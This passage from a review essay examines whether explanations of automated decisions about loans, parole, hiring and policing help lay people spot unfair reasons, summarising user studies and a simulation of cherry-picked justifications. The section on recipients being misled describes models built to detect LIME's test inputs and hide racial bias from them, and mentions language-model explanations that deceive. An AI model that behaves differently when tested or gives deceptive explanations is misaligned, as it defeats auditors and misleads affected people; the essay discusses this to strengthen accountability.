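Participants' own views mattered as much as the style of explanation. A third of them considered the use of race in the predictions fair or were neutral about it. This group didn't rate the original version as less fair than the corrected one, and they weren't much troubled to learn that a defendant of another race would have had a different prediction. By the researchers' standard they missed the fault, but they may have understood the explanation and not shared the view that using race is unfair. Participants who trusted machine learning in general also rated the predictions as fairer, especially if they saw an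 explanation that described the whole model.

These findings are less solid than they look. Dividing 160 people among two versions and four styles leaves about 20 in each group. The researchers expected the list of changes to work best on the original, more biased version, but the test for this gave p = 0.66. The result became significant (p = 0.03) only after they added participants' views to the analysis, and they had collected those views after the six judgements, when the explanations could already have influenced participants' answers. The cases that race decided were also close calls. In the original version, the model's confidence in these cases averaged only 52%. Someone who read that barely half of the identical past defendants had reoffended might reasonably object to such thin evidence without thinking about race.

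### What a reader has to know about a postcode

Most people who see "race" in a list of factors know that it is sensitive, but they get no such warning from "postcode −15". Suppose, as before, that one loan applicant in five lives in a penalised postcode, and that the minority makes up 80% of applicants there and 10% elsewhere. Two-thirds of minority applicants then lose 15 points, an average loss of 10 points across all minority applicants. Only one in 19 of the other applicants loses 15 points, an average loss of 0.8 across that group. If the minority made up 24% of applicants in both areas, each group would lose 3 points on average, but a penalised applicant would still see the same "postcode −15".

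She can see the problem only if she already knows who lives in the area. She may well know, since she lives there, but a reviewer in another city may not. Even that knowledge isn't enough. If members of the minority earn less on average, income is also a proxy for ethnicity, yet few people would want a bank to ignore income. So she also has to judge whether a postcode has any bearing of its own on repayment, and whether the norm allows the bank to count it.

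*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) directly compares a protected feature with a proxy. The study's 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with the help of an AI's prediction. Some saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. The researchers had added these features to real loan records so that women repaid less often, and had trained the models on the altered records. In every set of ten applicants, the AI predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

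About three-fifths of the participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. After judging ten applicants, everyone rated whether the AI was fair across genders. They then learned that its approval rate for women was less than 80% of its rate for men, which fails a standard American benchmark. In the university groups, some also got a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The rest learned only that systems can discriminate through proxies, such as postcodes for race. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

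In the table, a participant "approves" an applicant by predicting that the applicant will repay on time. The ratio is women's approval rate divided by men's. Results in brackets were not statistically significant.

| What participants received | Feature shown | Change in fairness rating | Change in approvals of women | Change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of contributions | Gender | −0.89 | −13 points | −0.13 |
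| Chart of contributions | University | (+0.11) | −7 points | −0.10 |
| News of the bias, with the chart | Gender | (−0.01) | +8 points | (+0.09) |
| News of the bias, with the chart | University | −0.43 | +7 points | +0.10 |
| News of the bias and the colleges, with the chart | University | −0.66 | +10 points | +0.16 |
| News of the bias and the colleges, no chart | University | −0.42 | (+8 points) | (+0.06) |

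The chart alone helped people notice the use of gender but not the use of women's colleges. In both cases, it led them to approve fewer women. Some participants' written comments suggest how this happened with the colleges. Without the chart, people relied on their own impressions of a university, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With the chart, one participant explained a women's college graduate's poor prospects by writing that she "didn't go to a good college", although the chart showed only that the college counted against her, not why.

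Telling people which colleges were associated with women clearly helped them recognise the bias. It also led to more equal decisions, but only among people who had the chart. People who had both the chart and this information recognised the bias more often than people who had neither, but their decisions were no more equal. For decisions, the information apparently did little more than undo the harm the chart had done.

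The effect of the extra information is also uncertain. Everyone answered a question about fairness between men and women just before the second set, and every group was told that the AI was biased, so some of the change could have come from the question itself or from practice. These factors are less likely to explain the difference between the groups that knew about the colleges and those that didn't, because their experiences were otherwise similar.

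A larger problem for studying detection is that every model in the experiment was biased, so the information may simply have made people more willing to call any AI unfair. The experiment may also have missed some objections, because Goyal and colleagues counted a "neutral" answer as agreement with the AI. Many participants who had learned about the colleges acknowledged the bias and then answered "neutral".

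People who recognised a bias also did not always reject it. One participant wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". In a narrow sense that participant was right, because women in the artificial records did repay less often, and the chart made people's predictions slightly more accurate. Someone who wants accurate predictions would therefore grade the same answers differently from someone who wants the bank to ignore gender.

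### Suspicion in the wrong places

Experiments have not yet settled whether people who notice a bad reason can tell which decisions to overturn. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* by giving people identical recommendations with different reasons. They asked 600 lay participants to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. Recruiters face a similar task when they search for candidates online, and women professors could miss out on job offers if a system mistakes them for teachers.

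One model used words related to the work, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict a person's gender, including pronouns and "husband" or "wife". The two models made the same recommendations for all 14 biographies. One group saw these recommendations without an explanation, while the other two groups saw highlights in the text marking the words that had influenced one of the models.

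Participants who saw the gendered words rated the AI as less fair, so they noticed something was wrong. They also overrode its recommendations more often, particularly when it had classified a woman as a teacher. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a university article about the study, reports that they were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override than people who saw the work-related words. But they were no better at choosing which recommendations to override, and neither kind of explanation made people more accurate than no explanation.

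With this mix of biographies, extra suspicion could leave accuracy unchanged. The AI classified six women as teachers, and three of them were. Someone who overrides two of these recommendations at random will, on average, correct one mistake and make another. They will mistake fewer women professors for teachers, which narrows the gap between the sexes in that kind of error, but they will mistake more women teachers for professors. With a more typical system that is right nine times out of ten, overriding at random would spoil nine correct recommendations for each mistake it fixed.

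By contrast, participants who saw the work-related words made decisions that moved further towards the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers. Their model made exactly the same errors, all of which followed that stereotype, but its explanations seemed reasonable. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that it isn't enough for an explanation to reveal whether a system uses sensitive information, because a system that doesn't use it can still treat groups unequally.

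This argument is convincing for wrong answers, but less so if using gender is itself the fault, because a participant can then agree that a woman is a teacher and still object to how the AI reached that answer. Participants could not record that objection during the task, since overriding the AI meant choosing "professor" instead of "teacher". Only the fairness rating they gave at the end could show that they had noticed the AI's use of gender. By that measure, the highlighted words did expose the problem, though only for the system as a whole.

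The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on what people do after they notice gender. In the loan study, participants approved fewer women when a chart revealed that the AI used gender, while in the biography study, highlighted gendered words led participants to overrule the stereotype more often. The displays may explain the difference. The loan chart showed gender beside the loan amount, occupation and other ordinary factors, so a participant could discount gender and still find plenty of reasons to agree with the AI. One participant did this, writing that the remaining negatives still pointed towards late repayment. In the biography study, the gendered model used none of the work-related words, so someone who discounted the pronouns and words like "wife" would have found fewer good reasons among the highlights to agree with the AI. Participants could also read the biography and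 form their own opinion, whereas nobody can tell from a loan file whether a stranger will repay.

If that is right, people may be especially likely to accept a single forbidden factor when it appears among many sensible ones, as it usually would in a real system. There is also some evidence that the influence lasts. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bidding in rental housing markets, in which explanations of a biased AI led people to make less fair decisions even after they had stopped seeing its predictions and explanations.

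Explanations that address fairness directly might help more than lists of factors. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested them on parole decisions and, according to its title, found that they improve fairness. But fairer decisions don't necessarily mean that people are better at noticing unfair reasons. In the biography experiment, people reduced one inequality between men and women without getting better at finding mistakes.

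### Irrelevant cues

Some unfair reasons have nothing to do with protected features. The formula that penalised patients for driving red sports cars used an irrelevant cue that no list of forbidden factors would include. Lay users can object to such cues by asking whether they make sense. One participant in the loan study found it "hilarious that the borrower's state and university is such a huge factor", but apparently did not connect the university with gender.

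That kind of common sense works only when a cue looks silly. A model can also learn a spurious cue, a feature that happened to accompany the outcome in its training records but has no bearing on it. Suppose a dishonest employee at one of the bank's branches approved dozens of fake loan applications, and nobody repaid the loans. A model trained on those records might take 8 points off everyone who applies at that branch, even years after the employee has left. An accurate list of weights would include "branch −8", but a reader could easily assume that the branch serves a poor area or that the bank has a good reason for the penalty.

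The gendered words in the biography study pose a similar difficulty. They included "dance", "art" and "engineering", which predict gender without referring to it. "Dance" was in the model's vocabulary because it helps to predict whether the person is a woman. But someone who sees it highlighted in a biography may well think of dance lessons and consider it a sensible clue that the person is a teacher, and they might even be right.

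With a what-if tool, the applicant at the penalised branch could switch to another branch and see her score rise by 8 points, but she still wouldn't know whether the penalty was sensible. To find out, she would have to learn why the branch once predicted default, and that information is in the bank's old files. An applicant at any other branch would be even less likely to find the fault, because the penalty wouldn't affect her score and an explanation of her case might never mention it.

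## Tools that justify a decision or help people challenge it

An applicant who finds "branch −8" in her list of weights still has to persuade the bank that the penalty is wrong. Most explanation aids don't help her do that, and some discourage it. For example, "With an income of 39 you would have got the loan" is *recourse*, advice on what to change to get a different answer next time. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that recourse presupposes that the present decision is correct. Someone who contests a decision assumes it may be wrong, and she needs evidence and a standard for judging the decision.

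Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that to contest a decision, people need transparency about both the system and the rationale for the decision, such as the bank's reasons for counting branches at all. Muralidharan and Savulescu go further, arguing that understanding why a decision is correct does more for contestability, procedural fairness and trustworthiness than transparency about how an algorithm works.

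A tool that can only give reasons why a decision is correct is of little use to someone who has received an incorrect one. To help that person, it must also give reasons against the decision.

### A challenge, a norm and some evidence

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer designed Algocate, an interactive tool for challenging automated decisions. When a user submits a challenge, the tool generates evidence for and against the decision by reference to norms. Henin and Le Métayer described their approach in *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021) and *Beyond explainability* (2022).

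According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the framework can do this only after people have written out all the norms for the decision in logical form and ranked the arguments by strength so that the tool can settle conflicts between them.

The loan example shows what this would involve. Suppose the bank gives a tool of this kind three norms:

1. Refuse applicants from groups in which fewer than 88% of past borrowers repaid.
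2. Approve applicants who have no missed payments and an income of at least 30.
3. Refuse nobody because of where they live.

The applicant with 25 points enters the challenge "You refused me because of my address." The tool recalculates her score with an address across the road, gets 40, and presents this as evidence that the refusal breaks the third norm. Her income of 34 and clean record also count against the refusal under the second norm. But if only 85% of past borrowers in her postcode repaid, the first norm supports it. In that case, the refusal is unjustified if the third norm outranks the first. If the bank has ranked the first norm highest, the refusal stands, and the applicant reads that the penalty is a sensible response to risk. If the bank left the third norm off the list, the tool has no norm to test her challenge against.

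Freiesleben and colleagues think the framework is right in principle to build on norms and justifications, but that doing so makes it hard to use in practice. A bank with 20 norms would have 190 pairs that might conflict. It would also have to turn phrases such as "likely to repay" into conditions that a computer can check. A list of norms written in advance would miss an irrelevant cue such as the red sports car. A general ban on irrelevant features would cover such cues only if the tool had a workable definition of irrelevance.

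Even an incomplete list of norms could help a lay user, though. One participant in the study by Goyal and colleagues supposed that the AI had a good reason to discriminate, and a tool that displayed the norm against discrimination would at least have given that participant an answer. The tool could also separate disputes about facts from disputes about norms, such as the disagreement over race among participants in the study by Dodge and colleagues.

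The applicant still has to enter the right challenge. If she suspects nothing about her address, she may write "My income is high enough", and the tool will give her evidence about income. Such a tool may therefore help people argue about a fault they have noticed more than it helps them notice one. Freiesleben and colleagues discuss Algocate's logic but report no user trials, so their account gives no evidence for or against this. A fair trial would compare the hits and false alarms of people who had the tool with those of people who had only the written norms.

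### True reasons for almost any decision

The organisation that made a decision usually chooses how to justify it. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, tested what such an organisation could justify if it chose in bad faith. They used records from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, for 6,172 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They treated 4,937 of these as public records of past cases and the other 1,235 as new cases to be decided and justified.

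Every justification had to be simple, verifiable and relevant. A simple justification cited at most two facts about the defendant, or three in a second version. To be verifiable, it had to pass a significance test on the public records. To be relevant, it had to fit the defendant and support the decision he received. A justification might be that people with a certain charge and number of earlier convictions are significantly more likely to reoffend than defendants in general. If the norm is that likely reoffenders should count as high-risk, this is evidence that the norm supports the decision.

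The organisation could cite six facts: three counts of juvenile offences, the number of earlier convictions, the degree of the charge and its description. It could not cite race, sex or age, because that would look improper. For each defendant, it searched the 21 groups he belonged to, six defined by a single fact and 15 by a pair. Whenever a group's 95% confidence interval didn't overlap with the one for all defendants, the organisation could use that group to justify one decision or the other. It needed only one group that supported the decision it had already made.

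Zhou and Joachims tried this on four sets of decisions. The first came from COMPAS, and the second from a deliberately racist system that ranked defendants by race alone. The third was perfect because it used the record of who had reoffended, and the fourth was random. The table shows how many of the 1,235 decisions the organisation could defend with up to two facts.

| Source of the decisions | Could justify either decision | Could justify only the decision made | Could justify only the opposite | Decisions it could defend |
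|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 846 | 284 | 105 | 91% |
| Racist system | 846 | 243 | 146 | 88% |
| Perfect system | 846 | 286 | 103 | 92% |
| Random system | 846 | 182 | 207 | 83% |

For 846 defendants, just over 68%, the records contained a usable reason to call the person high-risk and another to call the same person low-risk, so any system's decisions about them could be defended. The differences between the systems all come from the other 389 cases, where the evidence supported only one of the two labels. In those cases, the evidence supported 74% of the perfect system's decisions, 62% of the racist system's and 47% of the random ones. Allowing a third fact made almost no difference.

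A defendant therefore learns very little from receiving a justification. If he objected whenever the organisation couldn't justify its decision, he would object to 12% of the racist system's decisions and 8% of the perfect system's, which gives a d′ of about 0.2 for telling the two systems apart.

### How the trick works

Zhou and Joachims attribute the organisation's success to the multiple-comparisons problem, which arises when someone runs many tests and reports only those that worked. Even if none of the six facts were related to reoffending, a significance test at the usual 5% level would find a difference in one group out of 20, and half of these differences would point towards high risk. Each group would therefore have a 2.5% chance of supplying a reason to call the defendant high-risk. With 21 independent tests, the chance of finding at least one such reason would be 1 − 0.975²¹,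 or about 41%. When the defendant checks the one justification he receives, he finds that it is significant, but he can't know how many tests the organisation ran before it found one that suited it.

The standard remedy of demanding stronger evidence when someone has run more tests, for example by dividing the 5% threshold by 21, would probably not help much here, because luck can't account for most of the result. By the same arithmetic, luck alone would produce usable reasons for both decisions in about 17% of cases, whereas Zhou and Joachims found them in 68%. Many of the reasons must therefore reflect real differences between groups, and the organisation is choosing among true statements.

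A bank could do the same. Suppose 90% of its 2,000 past borrowers repaid. The rate was 84% among the 400 who had been in their job for less than four years, and 94% among the 1,500 with no missed payments. Both differences are significant by the standard Zhou and Joachims used, and the applicant with 25 points belongs to both groups. The bank cites her three years in the job to defend its refusal, but it could have cited her clean record to defend an approval. The postcode actually decided the case, but neither explanation includes it.

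The bank also leaves out the most informative comparison, which is with borrowers who were in both groups. If there were 300 of them and 91% repaid, that is about the average rate, so these two facts give the bank no particular reason to refuse her.

A statistically significant difference can also be small. If roughly half of all defendants reoffended, a gap of about four percentage points would be significant for a group of 2,000 of the 4,937 people in the public records. A court needs a better argument than "significantly more likely" to justify jailing someone over a gap that small.

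### Would people believe it?

The experiment by Zhou and Joachims was a simulation without human participants. They assumed that any justification meeting their three requirements would satisfy its recipient, which may be too pessimistic. One of their examples is the claim that people charged with a felony who have two juvenile felony convictions are significantly *less* likely to reoffend than others. Most lay users would find that odd and ask questions. But with so many reasons to choose from, an organisation acting in bad faith could usually pick one that sounded natural.

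Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied misleading explanations and user trust. In a news-headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, a language model's deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did. The justifications in the simulation might be even harder to resist, because they are true and anyone can confirm this by looking them up.

This is a problem for accounts that rely on the recipient's approval, such as Tajouri and colleagues'. If defendants accept whatever meets the three requirements, the racist system gets their approval in 88% of cases.

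The result also weakens an argument by Babic and colleagues. They warn that people become more disillusioned with a system when an explanation of it turns out to be unfaithful. They think justifications avoid this problem because they make no claim about what the system did. But an applicant may feel just as deceived when she learns that the bank had a respectable reason ready whether it approved or rejected her.

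Explanations that claim to describe the model can hide its bias as well. Zhou and Joachims mention earlier work in which researchers built a racist model to fool LIME, the method that tests a model on slightly altered copies of a person's file. If a model can detect those copies, it can apply a harmless formula to them while still using race for real people, so LIME's list of weights does not reveal the bias. In other work, researchers generated fair-looking rules for unfair models, and the rules still appeared faithful to the models. Both tricks depend on misrepresenting how the model works. The method that Zhou and Joachims tested is simpler, because the organisation needs only the decision and some old records.

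### When recipients compare cases

So far, each applicant has seen only the justification for their own decision. If applicants share these justifications, they can find contradictions. The bank justified refusing one applicant by saying she had been in her job for less than four years, but it approved another applicant with the same finances who had also been in his job for less than four years.

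Zhou and Joachims measured such contradictions by taking the justification given to one person, finding everyone it applied to, and calculating the share who had received the same decision. They called the average of these shares *sufficiency*. When they limited justifications to two facts and left out people whose decisions the organisation couldn't justify, sufficiency was 67% for COMPAS, 61% for the racist system, 66% for the perfect one and 49% for the random one.

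Even with the perfect system, which made every decision correctly, about a third of the people to whom its justifications applied had received the opposite decision. Any short reason leaves out facts that distinguish one person from another. A defendant who finds somebody with the same stated reason and a different result has found a contradiction, but he would often find one even if the system were perfect.

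Collecting more cases helps only slowly. The racist system's justifications conflicted with 39% of the decisions they applied to, compared with 33% for COMPAS. Even if defendants knew that 33% was normal, they would need roughly 570 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They wouldn't know this, and Zhou and Joachims found no obvious threshold at which an honest system's justifications become suspicious.

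They also tried two other measures, consistency and uniqueness. *Consistency* is the share of people given the same justification who also received the same decision. An organisation can get a perfect score by giving no justification whenever it has no supporting reason. When it had to give one in every case, consistency was 90% for COMPAS and 89% for the racist system. *Uniqueness* is the share of people whose justification nobody else received, and it was between 2% and 3% for all four systems. High uniqueness would be a warning sign, because if only one person receives a justification, there is no other case with the same justification to compare it with.

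A different comparison worked much better. Zhou and Joachims imagined auditors who ignore the official justifications and write their own, which may cite race. They allowed three facts per justification. For the racist system, sufficiency rose from 62% to 92%, because race explained its decisions far better than the official reasons did. For COMPAS, it rose only from 67% to 69%.

Auditors should be careful with small rises, though, because sufficiency also rose by about a percentage point for the perfect system, whose decisions didn't depend on race at all. A system that ranks people by race alone is also much cruder than anything a bank would run. A modest postcode penalty among several sensible factors would presumably produce a smaller rise, which auditors might not be able to distinguish from the rise for a system whose decisions don't depend on race.

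The auditors in this comparison needed many decisions, the facts of each case and a suspicion about race, but no explanation from the organisation. Zhou and Joachims conclude that full audits by outsiders may do more than a right to an explanation to establish whether a whole system is sound. They still see some value for individuals in explanations given in good faith, and they recommend open communication between the people affected. An applicant with one letter from the bank may therefore have the best chance of exposing a cherry-picked reason by finding other applicants.

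### Who chooses the norm and the evidence

Cherry-picking would be harder if someone other than the decision-maker chose the norms. A legislature or regulator could list them before anybody applies for a loan, and could rank the ban on postcode penalties above the bank's aim of avoiding risk. Freiesleben and colleagues instead hold the bank to its own principles, though they recognise that people may dispute those principles. For example, a student might argue that schools shouldn't penalise the use of generative AI in exams, or that a school accepts too high a risk of false accusations. But their framework addresses errors in the decision-maker's beliefs about a case, so it offers little to an applicant who thinks the bank correctly applied a bad norm.

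Outside norms aren't enough by themselves. The organisation in the simulation obeyed a rule against citing race and could still defend 88% of the racist system's decisions, because the rule restricted only what the justification could mention. A useful norm would restrict what the decision could depend on. The bank, for example, would have to show that the applicant would have received the same answer at another address, which it couldn't do by citing her years in the job, even truthfully.

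A norm can also require better evidence. "Applicants like you repay less often than average" is a weak argument when the bank chooses which applicants count as similar. The bank would have far fewer ways to defend a bad decision if it had to compare the applicant with borrowers who matched her on every relevant fact, and could refuse her only if their repayment rate fell below a published threshold. In the earlier example, it would have to report the 91% repayment rate for people with a short time in the job and a clean record. But close matches become scarce as the number of facts grows, and a repayment rate based on 12 borrowers would be too uncertain to show whether a refusal was justified.

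Another answer is to let the challenger choose the evidence. If the applicant names the comparison before anyone looks at the records, the bank can't search for one that suits it, and the chance of a misleading result falls back to that of a single test. But an applicant who sees the records first can search for a favorable comparison just as the bank could. In the simulation, 68% of defendants could have found a significant reason for whichever decision they wanted, including people whom the court had good grounds to consider dangerous. A tool that let only the challenger search this way would make it easier to object to every decision, justified or not, and would shift response bias without improving sensitivity. Both sides would have to follow a rule for choosing comparisons that was fixed in advance.

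### A right to run tests

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes using the law to give people evidence. In its opening example, a lender tells an applicant that it rejected her loan because of "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". This satisfies a requirement to explain but doesn't let her check whether the decision was correct. The paper argues that research on accountability has confused explanation with contestation. An explanation succeeds if the recipient understands the decision, while contestation succeeds if she can challenge it, which requires claims she can test.

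The paper's remedy includes what it calls counterfactual interrogation rights, which would let people affected by a decision change the inputs, see whether the outcome changes and use the results in an appeal. The organisation wouldn't have to disclose how its model works. The rights would cover decisions with serious consequences, such as refusing someone a job, credit or housing, removing online content or closing an account. Where the law provides no suitable procedure, the paper calls for new legislation or a new reading of existing regulations.

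In effect, this would give applicants a legal right to use the what-if tool. The results an applicant gets from it are much better evidence than a sentence the bank writes about her income, because she chooses the test and the result concerns the decision itself rather than a group of past borrowers.

Testing one entry at a time can still miss a fault. Suppose the bank divides its 15-point penalty into three, taking off 5 points each for the postcode, the branch and the phone network. An applicant whose finances earn her 38 points would score 23. Changing any one of the three entries would raise her score to 28, which is still too low, so she would have to change at least two to get the loan. If the tool shows outcomes but not scores, she might try every entry once and conclude that none mattered. With 20 entries, she would have 190 pairs to try.

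A dishonest bank might also treat tests differently from real applications, as the model built to fool LIME did. The applicant is partly protected, because the tool must reproduce her refusal when she enters her true details. If the bank removed the postcode penalty from the test version, she would score 40 and see that something was wrong. But the applicant with an income of 20 would be refused with or without the penalty, so she would notice nothing. Comparing test results with real applicants' decisions would be a stronger check, but it again requires people to share their cases.

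*Am I Being Treated Fairly?* (2025) starts from discrimination. It treats fairness partly as a person's right to get information about decisions that affect her and to use it to seek redress if they are discriminatory. Most technical work on fairness serves the specialists who build the systems, so the paper proposes combining several tools for the people affected. A combination does seem necessary for the postcode penalty. A test shows that the address mattered, figures on who lives there connect it with ethnicity, and the law provides the norm that makes this connection grounds for an objection.

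Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, lets people contest certain decisions made solely by automated means, but it doesn't set out a detailed procedure. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that existing EU law already entitles individuals to some of the evidence their framework calls for, including proof of false data and disagreement between equally good models. They also note that decision-makers often have little incentive to hand over material that could be used against them. An applicant can collect her own payslips, but she depends on the bank to train 100 alternative models and report how many would have approved her.

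## Decisions in unfamiliar domains

A loan applicant can get all the evidence she asks for and still not know how to interpret it. An explanation such as "Postcode −15" means little to someone who doesn't know who lives in those postcodes, whether a lender is allowed to consider an address, or how a scoring model comes to penalise one. An aid that teaches her one of these things can still leave her without the others.

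### Facts, norms and models

Field facts are what a professional knows about the subject of the decision, such as how often people who are new in their jobs fall behind on loans. Norms are the standards that apply to the decision. Everybody knows some of them, such as the ban on refusing applicants because they are women, but others are specialised, such as the rules on what a bank may infer from an address, which few people could state.

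Knowledge of how models work is more general than an explanation of one decision. It includes knowing that a model learns from old records, and that a weight describes a pattern in those records, not necessarily a cause. A reader without this knowledge may think "postcode −15" reflects the bank's considered opinion of the area.

| Aid | Field facts | Norms | How models work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, counterfactual or rule | None | None | How this model treated this applicant |
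| Similar past case | One other applicant's result | None | A hint, if the two cases differ in one respect |
| What-if tool | None | None | How this model reacts to the changes she tries |
| Written justification | Those the bank selects | The one the bank selects | Nothing |
| Description of the training data | Whom the bank's records cover | None | Where the model's patterns came from |
| Advice from experts in the field | Yes | Sometimes | Nothing |

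In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) showed users descriptions of training data in four scenarios and concluded that these descriptions could help people assess a system's fairness. In the loan example, users might learn from such a description that the bank had hardly any past borrowers in the penalised postcodes.

Most of the other aids rely on readers to supply the facts and norms of the field, and even one missing fact can matter. In the women's college experiment by Goyal and colleagues, participants presumably knew that a lender shouldn't penalise women, but the chart of contributions didn't help them notice the bias until they learned more about the bias, including which colleges were associated with women.

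### Defendants and forests

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) tested the same explanations on a familiar and an unfamiliar task. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether the main kind of tree in an area was spruce or fir. In a pilot, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject.

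Each person judged 32 cases. For each case, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. The model's confidence was high in some cases and low in others. A control group got no explanation. The others saw how important each feature was to the model, how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, similar past cases, or a counterfactual.

Wang and Yin wanted explanations to help people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it only as far as was warranted. The explanations' success varied greatly between tasks. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a 2022 follow-up, covers three experiments and adds a more complex model. Many explanations achieved none of the three aims on the unfamiliar task, but the list of feature contributions achieved more of them on the familiar task, even with the complex model.

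A knowledgeable reader can disagree with a list of feature contributions. Someone who thinks that a defendant's age matters a lot can question a model that gives it very little weight, but hardly anyone has a view on how much a hillside's altitude should count towards a prediction that spruce grows there.

The comparison can't establish that familiarity made the difference, because predicting trees differs from predicting crime in many other ways. The forest experiment was also smaller. If its five groups were equal, each had about 112 people, compared with 156 in the crime experiment, so the smallest difference it could reliably detect was almost a fifth larger. This seems too little to explain the whole contrast. A bigger worry is that the 83% were rating their own knowledge, and people can feel well informed about crime because they watch the news.

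### Adding the missing knowledge

A cleaner test keeps the task the same and changes what people know. Dikmen and Burns did this in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022). Non-experts invested in a simulator of peer-to-peer lending, in which private individuals lend to each other, with advice from an AI assistant. Some participants also had access to domain knowledge that expert decision-makers had identified. These participants relied less on the assistant when it was wrong, and they trusted it less, but their overall investing performance was no better.

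Dikmen's thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 60 participants. They saw the knowledge on a separate display, saw it as part of the assistant, or did not see it at all. The thesis also reports less reliance on wrong advice, but with better task performance and only a limited effect on opinions of the AI. The two accounts may measure performance differently, and with about 20 people per group, a modest gain could easily show up on one measure but not another.

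People who had just become more suspicious of the assistant would also have relied less on its wrong advice. Lower trust and unchanged performance would fit that explanation. The experiment suggests that domain knowledge may help, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge made people better able to tell wrong advice from right or only less willing to accept any advice.

Lay users already have some grasp of lending. In the pilot for *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), 121 online workers, who were not required to have lending expertise, followed correct AI recommendations more often than incorrect ones (p < 0.001), even without explanations. Most adults know something about wages and debts, which may make loans easier to judge than parole or organ allocation.

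More recently, Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) compared 180 lay users with 12 retired Dutch police officers in the predictive-policing study mentioned earlier, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*. Participants chose where to send patrols using investigation notes and an AI's suggestion, which came alone or with an explanation in text, pictures or both. No type of explanation made either group better at following the AI only when it was right.

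Over eight rounds, the AI was right four times and the notes five times. The officers chose the right place about four times on average and the lay users about three. Random guessing among the four places would have given about two correct answers, but a lay user who always followed the notes would have been right five times.

Participants' comments suggest that officers and lay users failed for different reasons. Half of the officers wrote that they had reasoned for themselves before looking at the AI's suggestion, and Mehrotra and colleagues think they used it to confirm their own judgement. One lay user deferred to the AI because "this task is very new to me", and 12 said they simply followed the AI when the explanation was hard to understand.

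The study was a poor test of whether police experience helps. The researchers decided in advance which answers were correct, without using real crimes, so police experience could hardly have helped anyone find them. The 12 officers were also split across four groups, with about three in each. Sunny's loan game, which also set out to examine expertise, had only 15 players in total.

Asking participants about their knowledge of each subject would help to separate subject knowledge from general ability. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rate their previous study of physics, logic, probability, ethics and public policy from none to advanced. Researchers can use such ratings to compare how the same person deals with bad advice in a subject she has studied and in one she hasn't.

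### How people make sense of a public system

In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people about an algorithm that Austria's Public Employment Agency piloted in 2018 but never put into regular use. It rated job-seekers' chances of finding work as high, medium or low, and an employee would confirm or correct the rating. People with high chances would get less support, and those with low chances would go to another facility. The algorithm compared everyone with a standard group of young men with secondary education. Being a woman lowered the score, and caring duties counted only for women.

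Participants saw a flowchart of the process with written comments, with a researcher's spoken explanation, or with buttons that revealed more text. Ten people got each version. They then judged the fairness of decisions about three job-seekers, explained how the algorithm would handle another job-seeker, and said why it ranked a man without caring duties above a similar woman who had them.

Schmude and colleagues looked for six signs of understanding drawn from research on learning: explaining, interpreting, applying, taking a critical perspective, empathising and reflecting on one's own beliefs. Nobody showed all six, but several people combined up to four in one answer. One participant disagreed with the algorithm about an older job-seeker because restaurants were so short of staff that they would overlook his age. The participant knew this fact about the field from everyday life.

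Participants who were looking for work tended to put themselves in the job-seeker's place. One, aged 51, thought a 49-year-old man should count as over 50 and get the extra support for that age group. People who had never dealt with the agency more often judged the system's usefulness in a detached way. Prior knowledge didn't seem to affect how many signs of understanding a person could combine, although people who worked in employment services could discuss such a system even before receiving the explanation.

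Participants couldn't look at the explanation again during the tasks, and many forgot parts of it. People with less education struggled more with this, and the written version caused the most difficulty. One car mechanic who had read it called a rating fair "because I was of the same opinion". He was checking the algorithm against his own estimate rather than a norm.

People who heard the spoken version talked, empathised and reflected more, so Schmude and colleagues see conversation as a promising way to explain such systems. This is plausible, but some of the difference probably came from who was in each group. The spoken group included three of the five employment professionals and three people looking for work, while the written group included one professional and no job-seekers. Job-seekers tended to empathise anyway.

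All participants could give some assessment of the algorithm's fairness, but the study didn't mark these assessments as right or wrong, which would have been hard to do. One job-seeker asked, "Do women automatically get less points?" They did, but in theory a lower score could also bring a woman more support. Whether the lower score wronged her depended on a factual question, what the agency would do with it, and a normative one, whether a public agency may treat women differently in order to help them. Some participants didn't consider these questions because they thought an algorithm couldn't be fair or unfair. Schmude and colleagues suggest that people may also need an explanation of what fairness means for such a system.

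### Is the missing norm to blame?

These difficulties suggest why explanations so often fail lay users. To object to a decision because of its reason, a person must learn the reason and compare it with a norm. An explanation gives her the reason, but if she doesn't know the norm, or knows it only as "be fair", she has nothing definite to compare the reason with. A more detailed explanation won't help, because it only tells her more about the reason.

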